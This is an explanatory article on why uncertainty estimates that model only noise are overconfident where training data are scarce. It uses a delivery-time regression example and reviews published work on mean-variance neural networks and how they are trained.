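# Why noise-only uncertainty estimates are too confident where training data are scarce

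## Noise, missing data and the part a noise-only estimate leaves out

A learned model is a rule for predicting an output from an input, which a computer works out from examples. These examples are the training data, and their inputs are the training inputs. Many models also give an interval, a standard deviation or a probability to indicate how far off a prediction may be. Often that figure measures only how much the outputs in the training data scatter around the model's predictions. This scatter accounts for nearly all of the error close to the training inputs, but it can account for very little far from them, where most of the error comes from having few or no examples to learn from.

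Suppose a restaurant delivers by bicycle and wants to tell customers when their food will arrive. It has records of the distance (the input) and time (the output) of past trips, none longer than 10 kilometres, and fits a model that predicts time from distance. Two 4-kilometre trips can still differ by a few minutes because of traffic lights, wind or a slow lift. This variation, called noise or aleatoric uncertainty, would remain even if the restaurant knew the exact average time for every distance. Noise is homoscedastic if it has the same size at every input and heteroscedastic if its size depends on the input. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give a heteroscedastic example in which a network estimates depth from photographs. Its predictions should have low uncertainty for a textured scene with strong vanishing lines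 and very high uncertainty for a featureless wall.

Now an order comes in from 20 kilometres away. Nobody has ridden that far, so besides the noise, the restaurant does not know the average time at that distance. Uncertainty about the true relation between distance and delivery time is called epistemic uncertainty. Here it comes from the lack of data at that distance, and a few dozen long rides would remove most of it, though no number of rides would remove the noise. Researchers disagree about how cleanly the two can be separated in general, but the difference is clear in the courier's case.

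The training distribution is the process that produces the restaurant's orders, and its support is the range of distances those orders can have, 0 to 10 kilometres. The 20-kilometre order is an out-of-distribution input, and predicting its time is extrapolation. If the records held only trips under 3 kilometres or over 8, predicting the time of a 5-kilometre trip would also be extrapolation, because 5 falls in a gap in the data, even though it lies between the shortest and longest trips.

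A noise-only estimate reports the fitted noise and adds nothing for doubt about the fitted relation. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, calls a single numerical prediction overconfident when its standard deviation or interval is small and the true value falls outside the interval. One miss proves little, though, since a correct 95% interval misses one time in twenty. Coverage, the share of true outputs that fall inside the stated intervals, is the better measure. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over a given set of inputs. It depends heavily on that set, so intervals can be well calibrated over last year's deliveries but very unreliable for the order from 20 kilometres away.

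### How noise and doubt add up

The records rarely single out one model. They leave a range of models plausible, and each of these gives, for an input x, a mean prediction μ(x) and a noise variance σ²(x). The law of total variance, a standard result of probability theory, states how these combine:

total predictive variance at x = average of σ²(x) over the plausible models + variance of μ(x) across the plausible models

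The proof uses the fact that a variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. Under any one model, the mean of the squared output is therefore σ² + μ². Averaging over the plausible models gives the average of σ² plus the average of μ². The overall mean is the average of μ, and subtracting its square leaves the average of σ² plus the variance of μ. The argument requires only that the variances are finite, so it also holds for models that aren't straight lines and noise that isn't bell-shaped.

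The records might support two models of the courier equally well. One puts the average time for 20 kilometres at 40 minutes and the other at 60, and both put the standard deviation of the noise at 5 minutes. The average noise variance is therefore 25. The means lie 10 minutes either side of 50, so their variance is 100. The total variance is 125, which gives a standard deviation of about 11 minutes. A noise-only estimate leaves out the 100 and gives a standard deviation of 5 minutes.

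Kendall and Gal apply the law to neural networks. They draw several settings of the network's weights (its adjustable internal numbers) from an approximation to the range that the data leave plausible, and run the input through the network once for each setting. They then add the average of the predicted noise variances to the spread of the predicted means, which is the doubt term. Ordinary training produces only one setting of the weights, and a single prediction has no spread, so the doubt term is zero at every input, near the data or far from it. This is true even if the network has an extra output that has learned the noise variance.

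Whether a noise-only estimate is enough depends on whether the inputs resemble the training data. Kendall and Gal argue that with very large data sets, which are common in image work, modelling the noise is the most effective approach because the data have removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. They add that noise estimates alone cannot identify examples from outside the data. These claims are consistent because data can reduce uncertainty only about inputs like those they contain. In 2021, Valdenegro-Toro surveyed real-world applications of computer vision and found that most used no uncertainty estimate. He also pointed out that many of the available methods could estimate only noise.

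### A straight line through eleven deliveries

In a simple model, we can calculate exactly the part that a noise-only estimate leaves out. Suppose the restaurant has recorded eleven trips, one at each whole kilometre from 0 to 10. The true relation between distance and average time is a straight line, and the noise is normal (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 1 unit of time, where a unit is five minutes. The restaurant knows the size of the noise but not the line, so it fits one by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded times.

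The fitted line passes through the average time at the average distance, 5 kilometres, so its height at x is the average time plus the fitted slope times (x − 5). Each ingredient has its own error:

- The average of eleven times, each with noise variance 1, has variance 1/11.
- The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the times, with weights equal to each trip's distance from 5 divided by the sum of the squares of those distances. That sum is 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 110, and the variance of the slope comes to 1/110.
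- At distance x the error in the slope counts (x − 5) times over, which multiplies its variance by (x − 5)².

The error in the average and the error in the slope are uncorrelated, because the distances from 5 sum to zero, so their variances add. The new delivery has noise of its own, with variance 1, independent of the old trips. The variance of the prediction error is therefore

1 + 1/11 + (x − 5)²/110.

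For n training inputs with mean x̄ and sum of squared deviations SXX, and noise variance σ², the same steps give σ² × (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/SXX). This is the prediction-interval formula taught in regression courses. Carnegie Mellon University's 2015 lecture notes, *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model*, derive it and split it, as the law of total variance does, into the noise about the line and the uncertainty about where the line is. Weisberg notes in *Applied Linear Regression* that the part due to the estimated coefficients is usually much smaller than the noise when the new input resembles the training inputs, but can dominate when the new input is very different.

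A noise-only 95% interval for the courier is the fitted line ±1.96 at every distance. The actual error at x is normal with the variance just derived, so the interval's coverage is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within 1.96 divided by the square root of that variance. Coverage is 94% at 5 kilometres, where the variance is 1.09, and 91% at 10 kilometres, the edge of the data. It averages 93% over new trips spread evenly across the eleven recorded distances, so checking the intervals against new deliveries of the usual sort would reveal very little wrong. Beyond the data, coverage falls to 73% at 20 kilometres, where the variance is 3.14, and to 34% at 50 kilometres, where the variance is 19.5.

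When the interval also includes the uncertainty about the line, its half-width becomes 2.05 at 5 kilometres, 3.47 at 20 and 8.66 at 50, and coverage returns to 95% everywhere, as long as the true relationship is a straight line.

These percentages are averages over many repetitions of the whole exercise, each with eleven new trips and a newly fitted line, a qualification that Carnegie Mellon University discusses at some length. The restaurant has only one line. If that line is exactly right at 20 kilometres, the noise-only interval covers 95% of deliveries there. If the line is off by one standard deviation of its own error (1.46 units, or about 7 minutes), coverage falls to 69%, and if it is off by two, to 17%. The restaurant cannot tell from the eleven trips how far off its line is, and the same error will affect every further delivery at 20 kilometres.

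In practice, the size of the noise is also unknown. The standard remedy is to estimate it from the fitted line's residuals and replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution, about 2.26 for eleven points. This widens the interval by the same factor at every input, so it doesn't account for the added uncertainty far from the training data.

Real data show a similar pattern to the courier's. Weisberg analyzes seventeen measurements of the boiling point of water and the air pressure, made by Forbes in the nineteenth century. The boiling points average about 203 degrees Fahrenheit, and the estimated standard deviation of the noise is 0.379. For a new reading at 200 degrees, the full standard error of prediction is 0.393, which is 4% higher than the noise alone. At 180 degrees, the same formula gives a standard error of about 0.54, about 43% higher than the noise.

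### Hidden extrapolation

With one input, it is easy to see that 20 kilometres lies outside a range that ends at 10. With several inputs, it is easy to leave the data without noticing. The textbook *Applied Linear Statistical Models* warns of such "hidden extrapolations" and illustrates them with two predictors whose observations occupy a limited joint region. A new point can lie within the observed range of each predictor and still be well outside that region. A scatter plot shows the problem for two predictors, but it cannot show ten dimensions at once. Ecologists also use "extrapolation" in this wide sense. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019) warn in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* that predictions may be unreliable when an input lies outside the range of individual variables or forms a new combination of them.

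The prediction-interval formula also works with several inputs. The variance is still σ² × (1 + leverage), where leverage depends only on the inputs. If X is the table of training inputs (one row per example, with a column of ones for the intercept) and x is the new row, leverage is xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. For the courier's line, this is 1/11 + (x − 5)²/110, as before. In general, as Bartley and colleagues show for the training points, leverage equals 1/n plus 1/(n − 1) times the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the centre of the data and accounts for correlations between the inputs.

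Those correlations can make a noise-only interval far too narrow even when each input is within its usual range. Suppose the restaurant adds a second input, the number of traffic lights on the route, which has a correlation of 0.95 with distance because longer routes pass more lights. With eleven training trips, a trip 1.5 standard deviations above average in both inputs, roughly a 10-kilometre ride with the usual number of lights for its length, has a leverage of 0.32, and a noise-only 95% interval has 91% coverage. A trip just as long but 1.5 standard deviations below average in lights, say along a canal path, has a leverage of 9.1. The restaurant has seen trips that long and trips with that few lights, but coverage drops to 46%, lower than for a 20-kilometre trip in the model with distance alone.

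In *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022) fitted a linear model of disease progression to ten measurements on several hundred diabetes patients. They then searched for the inputs with the highest predicted progression, keeping each measurement within its observed range. The inputs they found had a leverage of 8.62, while the largest leverage of any patient in the training data was 0.18. These inputs combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is physically impossible because LDL is part of the total. If a possible patient had the same leverage and the linear model still held, the standard deviation of the prediction error would be 3.1 times that of the noise, and a noise-only 95% interval would have about 47% coverage.

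Leverage can also be used to flag extrapolation. One rule, which goes back to the statistician Cook, counts a prediction as extrapolation when its leverage exceeds the largest leverage in the training data. A looser rule, which Ash and colleagues also describe, sets the limit at two or three times the average leverage. On the courier's line, the boundary is at exactly 10 kilometres under Cook's rule and at about 12 kilometres when the limit is three times the average.

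Neither rule detects a gap in the middle of the data. Suppose the restaurant had five trips at 0 kilometres, five at 10 and none between. The prediction variance would be lowest at 5 kilometres, where it equals 1.1, even though the nearest recorded trip is 5 kilometres away. That figure is correct if the true relationship is a straight line, because two well-measured ends determine the middle. But with no deliveries recorded at that distance, the confidence depends on the assumption of straightness. Ash and colleagues designed their method to detect broken correlations, and leave extrapolation between clusters of data to future work.

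### A bend that the data barely show

So far, both the true relation and the restaurant's fitted model have been straight lines. Penn State's course page *Prediction Interval for a New Response* limits the formula to cases where the new input lies within the scope of the model, the relation is linear, and the errors are independent and normal with equal variances. An order from 20 kilometres away may fall outside the model's scope, and the relation may not be linear at that distance.

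Suppose that riders slow down as they tire, which adds a bend of 0.02(x − 5)² to the true average time. The restaurant doesn't know this and still fits a line. A line cannot represent the true relation, a condition statisticians call misspecification. The bend averages 0.2 over the eleven trips, and because the distances are symmetric around 5, it does not change the fitted slope on average. The fitted line is therefore 0.2 higher on average, and the true average time differs from it by 0.02(x − 5)² − 0.2. Within the range of the data, this error is at most 0.3 units, or a minute and a half. At 20 kilometres it is 4.3 units, or more than twenty minutes.

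The table gives the coverage of a nominal 95% interval in each situation. The full interval includes uncertainty about the line.

| Distance (km) | Average miss caused by the bend | Noise-only interval, truth straight | Noise-only interval, truth bent | Full interval, truth bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 73% | 9% | 32% |
| 50 | 40.3 | 34% | 0% | 0% |

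In the first two rows, the bend lowers coverage by about one percentage point. At 20 kilometres, it lowers the noise-only interval's coverage to 9% and the full interval's to 32%. The full interval's coverage was exactly right when the true relationship was a straight line.

The restaurant would probably not have found the bend in its own records. A test aimed specifically at curvature, at the usual 5% level, would detect a bend of this size in eleven such trips about 9% of the time, which is little better than its rate of false alarms. If the restaurant estimated the noise variance from its line's errors, the bend would raise the expected estimate only from 1 to 1.04.

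Increasing the data to a hundred trips at each of the eleven distances reduces the variance due to the uncertain line at 20 kilometres from 2.14 to 0.02, so the full interval shrinks until it nearly matches the noise-only one. The line still misses by 4.3, so both intervals cover only about 1% of deliveries at that distance, down from 32% for the full interval. However, running a test for curvature on the 1,100 trips would reveal the bend almost every time.

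The published examples follow the same pattern. Bartley and colleagues fit a line relating the logarithms of phosphorus and chlorophyll in American lakes. The line fits well enough over a moderate range, but the trend does not continue into very nutrient-poor or very nutrient-rich water. Carnegie Mellon University's notes include a regression of deaths in Chicago on temperature, with thousands of observations. The confidence limits for the line widen away from the average temperature, but not enough to contain the estimate from a flexible curve. According to the notes, this is a sign that the line makes systematic mistakes at high temperatures. In Forbes's boiling-point data, thermodynamics implies that the logarithm of pressure is nearly linear in the reciprocal of absolute temperature, not in temperature itself. Apart from one stray reading, Weisberg's seventeen points fall close to a straight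 line on either scale, so the choice scarcely matters within that range of altitudes.

### Noise, uncertain parameters and a wrong form

The courier's error at 20 kilometres has three sources. Noise contributes a variance of 1 at every distance. Uncertainty about the parameters, the height and slope of the line, contributes 2.14. This grows with the square of the distance from the centre of the data and shrinks as trips accumulate. The line's wrong form contributes a systematic error of 4.3, or 18.5 when squared. This also grows with distance, but more trips of the same lengths don't reduce it. At 10 kilometres, which is within the data, the order is reversed. Noise contributes 1, parameter uncertainty 0.32 and the wrong form 0.09, so the error there is mostly noise.

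The noise at a given input doesn't depend on where the training examples lie, so a noise estimate need not rise at unfamiliar inputs and can't be relied on as a warning. An example from Valdenegro-Toro shows this, although he uses it to contrast an ordinary network with an ensemble (a group of networks trained for the same task) whose spread widens outside the data. His data follow a sine curve for inputs between −π and π, with noise whose standard deviation is 0.15(1 + e⁻ˣ). The standard deviation is about 3.6 at the left edge of the data, 0.30 in the middle and 0.16 at the right edge, and it keeps falling towards 0.15 beyond that. A perfect noise estimate would therefore be smallest to the right of the training data, where no examples show how the curve continues.

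Uncertainty about a model's parameters and uncertainty about its form are both epistemic, and the division between them depends on which models are considered. The variance of the mean across plausible models includes only the models considered. If these are all straight lines, the variance can't account for a bend, however likely the rider is to tire. The restaurant could include curves by fitting a term in (x − 5)² along with the line. The error of form then becomes one more uncertain parameter, and the interval again has 95% coverage when the true relationship bends.

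Allowing for curvature widens the interval much more at 20 kilometres than at 10. At 10 kilometres the half-width goes from ±2.25 to ±2.46. At 20 kilometres it goes from ±3.47 to ±14.8, or from about 17 minutes to 74, because the eleven short trips barely constrain the curvature, which the formula extrapolates 15 kilometres from the centre. Adding a term in (x − 5)³ would widen the interval further, and the eleven trips provide almost no evidence about how many such terms to allow.

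## How a network learns a noise variance where data are few or absent

In the courier example, the restaurant knew the size of the noise, which was the same at every distance. A mean-variance network has to learn the noise along with the prediction, and the noise can differ between inputs. For each input x, the network outputs a predicted mean μ(x) and a predicted noise variance σ²(x). Nix and Weigend's 1994 paper *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* introduced this design by adding a second output to an ordinary regression network. Most later work on the problem keeps the two outputs and changes how the network trains.

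### Squared errors as the target

Every record contains a delivery time, which serves as the target for the mean. No record contains a variance. Nix and Weigend derive a target for it by assuming that the outputs at x follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability density of an observed output y is then

exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)) / √(2πσ²).

Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the negative log-likelihood, a loss that is low when the predicted distribution gives the observed outputs high probability:

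½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + a constant.

Training minimises the sum of this loss over all the training examples. Raising the predicted variance reduces the squared-error term but increases the logarithm term, so the loss is high when the variance is either too small or too large. Suppose a delivery takes 10 minutes longer than predicted. Without the constant, the loss is 3.6 if the predicted standard deviation was 5 minutes, 2.8 if it was 10, and 3.1 if it was 20.

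The derivative of the loss with respect to σ² shows where the balance lies:

(σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴).

The derivative is zero when σ² equals the squared residual, (y − μ)². When σ² is smaller than that, the derivative is negative and a training step raises σ², and when it is larger, a step lowers it. As Nix and Weigend point out, training the variance output therefore amounts to training a second network whose targets are the squared errors of the first. Where many examples lie close together, a smooth variance function cannot match each squared error, so it settles near their average.

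That average is the scatter of the outputs around the fitted curve, which includes the curve's own error as well as noise. If the curve is systematically wrong somewhere in the data, the squared errors there are larger, so the predicted variance rises. Nix and Weigend used this to study a recording of laser intensity whose only known noise was rounding error of at most half a unit. The network's predicted standard deviations ranged from 0.5 to about 6.9, so the larger ones mostly came from places where the network fitted the series badly. A mean-variance network can thus account for a wrong functional form, but only where training examples show the error.

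The method works well with plenty of data. In a synthetic test, Nix and Weigend trained on 1,000 points with a single input and then drew 100,000 new points from the same interval. Of the new errors, 67.0% were within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact normal distribution. On the harder laser series, 94.9% of the training errors were within two predicted standard deviations, but only 88.0% of the errors on about 24,000 further points were.

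### Where the loss has no terms

The loss sums only over the training inputs. The restaurant's records stop at 10 kilometres, so no term in the sum depends on what the network outputs at 20. Any change to a trained network's mean and variance beyond 10 kilometres would leave the loss the same, provided both stayed unchanged up to that distance. The loss therefore does not favour one of these functions over another, and the variance at 20 kilometres comes from choices unrelated to how little is known about such trips.

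One of those choices is the function that keeps the variance positive. Nix and Weigend pass the network's final weighted sum through an exponential. Several later networks use the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), which is close to a straight line once z is a few units above zero. Suppose the noise variance rises from 1 at 0 kilometres to 2.7 at 10, and the final weighted sum is a straight line in distance. At 5 kilometres, an exponential output gives a variance of 1.65 and a softplus output gives 1.78, a difference too small to detect from the restaurant's trips. The exponential and softplus outputs are 7.4 and 4.8 at 20 kilometres, and 148 and 11 at 50 kilometres. If the noise variance had instead fallen from 1 to 0.37 over the recorded distances, the exponential output would continue down to 0.14 at 20 kilometres, a standard deviation of less than two minutes.

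The network's random starting weights can matter too. Many networks are built from units that output zero until a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold. If a unit's threshold lies at 15 kilometres, it outputs zero on every training trip, so the gradient for its weights is zero and they stay at their starting values. Those values then help set the predicted variance beyond 15 kilometres. Regularisation, such as a penalty that shrinks the weights, would push the unit's contribution towards zero and flatten the variance towards a constant, but with or without it the variance would not reflect the missing data.

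Chance in the training data adds to the arbitrariness. Suppose the true noise is the same at all distances, the restaurant has ten trips at each whole kilometre from 0 to 10, and the logarithm of the predicted variance is a straight line in distance. Even if the mean is known exactly, the typical error of the fitted variance under standard large-sample theory is about 14% at 5 kilometres, a factor of 1.9 at 20 kilometres, and a factor of nearly 7 at 50 kilometres. The fitted variance is about as likely to be too high as too low.

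A learned variance need not be low outside the data. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) shows this in a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data from points in a small "latent" space. The training data, four-dimensional points made from two crescent shapes, occupied only part of that space. The predicted variance, mapped on a grid across the whole latent space, was low where there were data and followed no sensible pattern elsewhere.

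### Why a few examples give too small a variance

Where there are a few examples, the loss does have terms, but the fitted noise variance is too small on average. Suppose k trips cover the same distance and the network fits their mean travel time freely. The fitted mean is the average of the k times, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from it. This variance comes out too small because the average lies closer to these particular times than the true mean does. Bishop and Qazaz, in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, start from the textbook result that, over many repetitions, the fitted variance averages (k − 1)/k times the true noise variance.

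A further delivery at that distance has its own noise with variance σ², and the fitted mean differs from the true mean by an error with variance σ²/k. The prediction error therefore has variance (k + 1)/k times σ². The fitted variance is smaller by 2σ²/k. Half of this shortfall comes from underestimating the noise, and the other half is the epistemic uncertainty about the mean, which the fitted variance leaves out.

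With two trips of 30 and 40 minutes, the fitted mean is 35 and the fitted variance is 25. The usual unbiased estimate of the noise variance is 50, which gives a prediction error variance of 75, three times the fitted variance. The table gives the averages for other numbers of trips, with the true noise variance set to 1. The last column shows how often a new trip falls within 1.96 fitted standard deviations of the fitted mean; the intended coverage is 95%.

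| Trips at that distance (k) | Average fitted variance | Variance of the prediction error | Ratio | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 94% |

Coverage with two trips is only 54% partly because the fitted variance varies so much from one pair of trips to the next. If the two trips happen to take nearly the same time, the interval has almost no width.

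A network's prediction at one distance also depends on trips at nearby distances. For a straight line, leverage takes the place of 1/k. At a training input with leverage h, the squared residual averages (1 − h) times the noise variance, while the squared error on a new delivery at the same distance averages (1 + h) times the noise variance. A more isolated example has higher leverage and pulls the line towards itself, so the line appears to fit it better. Suppose the restaurant adds one 20-kilometre trip to its original eleven. That trip is far from the others and has a leverage of 0.68. Its squared residual averages 0.32 times the noise variance, but the squared error on the next 20-kilometre delivery averages 1.68 times the noise variance, more than five times as much.

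A more flexible mean makes this worse. If the curve passes exactly through the lone 20-kilometre trip, the squared residual is zero and the next delivery's squared error averages 2. The loss then has no minimum for the variance at that point, because it keeps falling as σ² shrinks towards zero. Bishop and Qazaz note this extreme case and measure the harm done by a milder form. They generated 100 data sets of ten points each from a sine curve, with noise that depended on the input. They fitted both mean and variance to each set, using five adjustable weights for each, and tested the result on the other 99 sets. Maximising the likelihood occasionally gave such tiny variances that they left those runs out of the average, but the average log-likelihood of a test point was still −17.1. It was −1.38 when they allowed for uncertainty in the mean while estimating the variance.

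Their remedy averages the likelihood over all plausible mean functions instead of using only the best-fitting one. In the simplest case, a single unknown mean, this replaces division by k with division by k − 1. With two trips, this corrects the noise variance to σ², but the prediction error has variance 1.5σ², so half of the shortfall remains.

### Too confident with 500 points

Detlefsen and colleagues found that the problem can persist even where data are dense, contrary to what the table suggests. They drew 500 inputs uniformly at random between 0 and 10 and generated outputs from the curve x·sin(x), with a noise variance of 0.09(1 + x²). The standard deviation of the noise grows from 0.3 at x = 0 to about 3 at x = 10. They trained one network for the mean and another for the variance by minimising the negative log-likelihood. Inside the range of the data, the learned mean followed the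 true curve almost perfectly, but the learned variance was well below the true variance. Outside that range, the mean predicted poorly, and the variance did not rise to reflect this.

A shortage of points cannot easily explain the low variance inside the data. If a fitted curve has twenty adjustable coefficients, its average leverage over 500 points is 20/500, so the squared residuals shrink by only 4% on average. Detlefsen and colleagues look for the cause in how networks train, with each step using a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. They analyse this with a "local likelihood", in which each example's estimate draws on nearby examples, with closer ones weighted more heavily. If a mini-batch contains an example but none of its neighbours, both the mean and the variance there have to be estimated from one observation. The mean moves towards that observation, but the variance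 gets no usable information. A data set can therefore be dense enough to fit the mean even when its mini-batches are too sparse to fit the variance.

Three of their changes follow from this diagnosis. They build each mini-batch from groups of neighbouring points and reweight the examples to avoid overcounting those in crowded neighbourhoods. They update the mean and the variance in turn, treating one as known while updating the other. They also have the network output a distribution over possible variances instead of one value, which turns the predicted normal distribution into a t-distribution with heavier tails. The fourth change is a formula that raises the variance with distance from the training data, which they build into the network as an assumption rather than have it learn from the loss.

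The combined method gave the best test likelihood on ten of thirteen standard regression data sets, and the ordinary mean-variance network gave the worst on twelve. The neural methods differed much less in the accuracy of their means, so most of the gain came from better variances. When Detlefsen and colleagues tested each change separately on four of these data sets, the neighbourhood batches and the distribution over variances, which both concern the noise near the data, helped most.

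However, the loss does not always produce low variance in the toy problem. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, repeated the problem with the ordinary negative log-likelihood and obtained well-calibrated variances across the training range. They showed the models with the best validation loss, and ten repeated runs gave similar variances. A mean-variance network's confidence inside dense data evidently depends on details such as when training stops. Outside the data, the loss has no terms, and changing these details cannot add them.

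### Badly fitted points lose their influence

Seitzer and colleagues were concerned with a failure in the other direction, in which the network reports too much noise. The derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the mean is

(μ − y)/σ².

The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean is the ordinary error divided by the predicted variance, so examples with a high predicted variance have little influence on the mean. This is sensible if those examples are noisy, and Kendall and Gal count it as an advantage. But early in training, the predicted variance is also high wherever the network has not yet learned the curve. Those examples then have less influence, so the network is less likely to ever learn the curve there.

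Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this on a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01, which any reasonable network should be able to fit. A network trained on the squared error alone fitted it in about 100,000 updates. A network trained on the negative log-likelihood still hadn't fitted part of the wave after ten million. It first learned roughly the best straight line and set the variance to match the errors. It then began to fit the curve at one end, where the variance shrank. The typical error in the unfitted part is about 0.28, or 28 times the noise's standard deviation. When the variances match the errors, a unit of error there has about 1/800 of the influence of one in the fitted part, so by the end of training the unfitted examples counted as if they were almost never sampled.

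Nix and Weigend described this problem in 1994 and recommended training in three phases to avoid it: the mean alone on half of the data, then the variance on the other half with the mean frozen, then both together. Seitzer and colleagues instead multiply each example's loss by σ²ᵝ, its predicted variance raised to the power β, and treat that factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary loss, while at β = 1 the variance cancels from the mean's gradient, which then equals that of squared error. They recommend β = 0.5 as a compromise. On a simulated task of predicting how an object slides when an agent acts on it, this reduced the typical error of the predicted mean from 0.0192 to 0.0064. The examples that the ordinary loss had underweighted were the most important, because they captured the physical interactions.

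This trap is especially likely where data are scarce, because a few remote examples have little influence on the fit when most of the data lie elsewhere. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, again using the curve x·sin(x), with 498 noisy points between 2.5 and 7.5 and one isolated point on either side, at 0.5 and 9.5. The ordinary mean-variance network quickly fitted the points in the middle but missed the one at 9.5 by a wide margin. It then raised the variance there, which left that point with almost no influence on the mean. Setting β to 0.5 did not fully solve the problem. The same network trained only to predict the mean passed through both isolated points.

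Stirn and colleagues propose a fix that makes the training of the mean independent of the variance. It cancels the predicted variance from the gradient for the mean, as β = 1 does, and also prevents the variance output from changing any layers that the two outputs share. The mean is then the same as it would be if the network had no variance output, and they call such a model "faithful". On eleven standard data sets, its mean was never less accurate than that of the mean-only network, and on some it was far more accurate than under ordinary training. For the resistance of yacht hulls, the typical error fell from 0.657 to 0.023 standard deviations of the output.

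The improvement in the variance is less clear. Stirn and colleagues report that the faithful model has the best or equal-best calibration on eight of the eleven data sets, but their count leaves out any model whose mean is less accurate than the mean-only network's, which excludes the ordinary network on nearly all of them. The faithful model's published calibration error is lower than the ordinary network's on six of the eleven. All of these measurements use held-out examples from the same data sets, so they cover only familiar inputs.

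The isolated-point experiment also makes the repaired networks look slightly better than they are, because Stirn and colleagues placed both isolated points exactly on the true curve, without noise. A mean that passes through the point at 9.5 is therefore right. If that point had been noisy like the others, the same network would still have passed through it and missed the true curve by the amount of the noise. A network cannot estimate the size of the noise from one example, so it has to infer the variance at 9.5 from the trend elsewhere in the data. In that situation, the ordinary network's high variance is arguably the safer mistake, although the network reports it for the wrong reason and learns nothing from the example.

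### What a correct noise estimate still omits

Bishop and Qazaz's averaging and Detlefsen and colleagues' neighbourhood batches counter an underestimate of the noise. The changed gradients mainly improve the mean, which also improves the variance because a badly fitted mean no longer inflates the squared errors. Even if these repairs together made σ²(x) equal the true noise variance at every input, a noise-only interval could still be too narrow. The restaurant with eleven trips had the true noise variance, and its noise-only interval still covered only 73% of deliveries at 20 kilometres.

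In *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, Williams, Qazaz and colleagues studied the missing term, uncertainty about the fitted relation, for models that are linear in their weights. They found that where data are dense, the variance due to uncertain weights can be roughly inversely proportional to the density of the data. This is the σ²/k in the trips example above. Doubling the number of examples near an input halves this term but leaves a correct noise estimate unchanged, so a better noise estimate cannot replace it.

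Fitting the variance to held-out data, not used to train the mean, comes closer. Nix and Weigend swapped the halves of their data because a variance fitted to the training errors would be seriously too low if overfitting had shrunk them. A held-out error contains the noise of a new observation plus the fitted mean's error at that input. With k training trips at a distance, held-out squared errors average (k + 1)/k times the noise variance, compared with (k − 1)/k for training errors. A variance fitted to held-out errors therefore includes both the noise and the uncertainty about the mean, at least on average and at inputs with enough held-out examples.

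*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) explains why modern networks need this protection more than those of 1994. Large networks often have enough weights to fit every training output exactly, including its noise. As the residuals approach zero, the only term left in the gradient for the variance pushes the variance down, and this push grows stronger as the variance shrinks. In the paper's experiments, networks that learned the mean and variance together predicted variances close to zero. The order of the variances was often still right, however, and multiplying them all by one constant, fitted on held-out data, restored a reasonable scale.

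Jordahn and colleagues leave the trained mean network unchanged and learn the variance from the activity of its hidden layers on held-out examples. For each layer, they fit a weighted sum of that activity, passed through softplus, to predict the variance, and then they average the predicted distributions. The last layer alone usually works worse than the middle ones. It can lose information that matters for the noise but not for the mean, or hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. On most targets in their tests, a more flexible predictor could recover the information from the last layer, which points to the second explanation, but this predictor was very sensitive to how strongly they regularised it.

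For one molecular energy in QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules, the method reached a test negative log-likelihood of −3.46. Four kinds of jointly trained network reached between −2.32 and −2.98, even after rescaling. For a closely related energy, the method beat these networks using only 200 held-out molecules. It also works on models that are too large to retrain, including two trained on 100 million molecules. However, Seitzer and colleagues' loss did better on California house prices and slightly better on predicting songs' release years.

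When Jordahn and colleagues trained until the mean had converged, they did not see the trap that Seitzer and colleagues describe. They suspect that earlier researchers encountered it because they used the likelihood on validation data to decide when to stop training or which settings to choose. This may explain why the trap appears in only some experiments, but it doesn't explain why the sine wave remained unfitted after ten million updates.

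Held-out examples come from the same process as the training examples, so they are scarce or absent in the same places. If the restaurant sets aside many further trips between 0 and 10 kilometres and fits a constant variance to the prediction errors on them, the fitted variance is 1.18 on average, compared with a noise variance of 1. Using the fitted variance at 20 kilometres raises the coverage of the interval from 73% to 77%. The actual error variance there is 3.14, but no held-out trip provides evidence of it. If the fitted variance depends on distance, its value at 20 kilometres again comes from the form of the function and from chance.

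Jordahn and colleagues tested how such variances behave on unfamiliar inputs by mixing QM9 test molecules with molecules from another collection, Alchemy. They report how often a randomly chosen Alchemy molecule gets a higher variance than a randomly chosen QM9 molecule; chance would give 50%. Across ten properties, the figure ranged from 40% to 97% for the four kinds of jointly trained network, and from 71% to 96% for the variances they fitted afterwards. Only the 40% figure was below chance, and it varied widely between training runs, so the learned variance was usually higher on the Alchemy molecules. Although all the networks learned from the same molecules, how well the variance separated the two collections depended on the property and the training method. The measure also compares only the order of the variances, so an Alchemy molecule can have a higher variance than nearly every QM9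 molecule and still have an interval much too narrow for its error.

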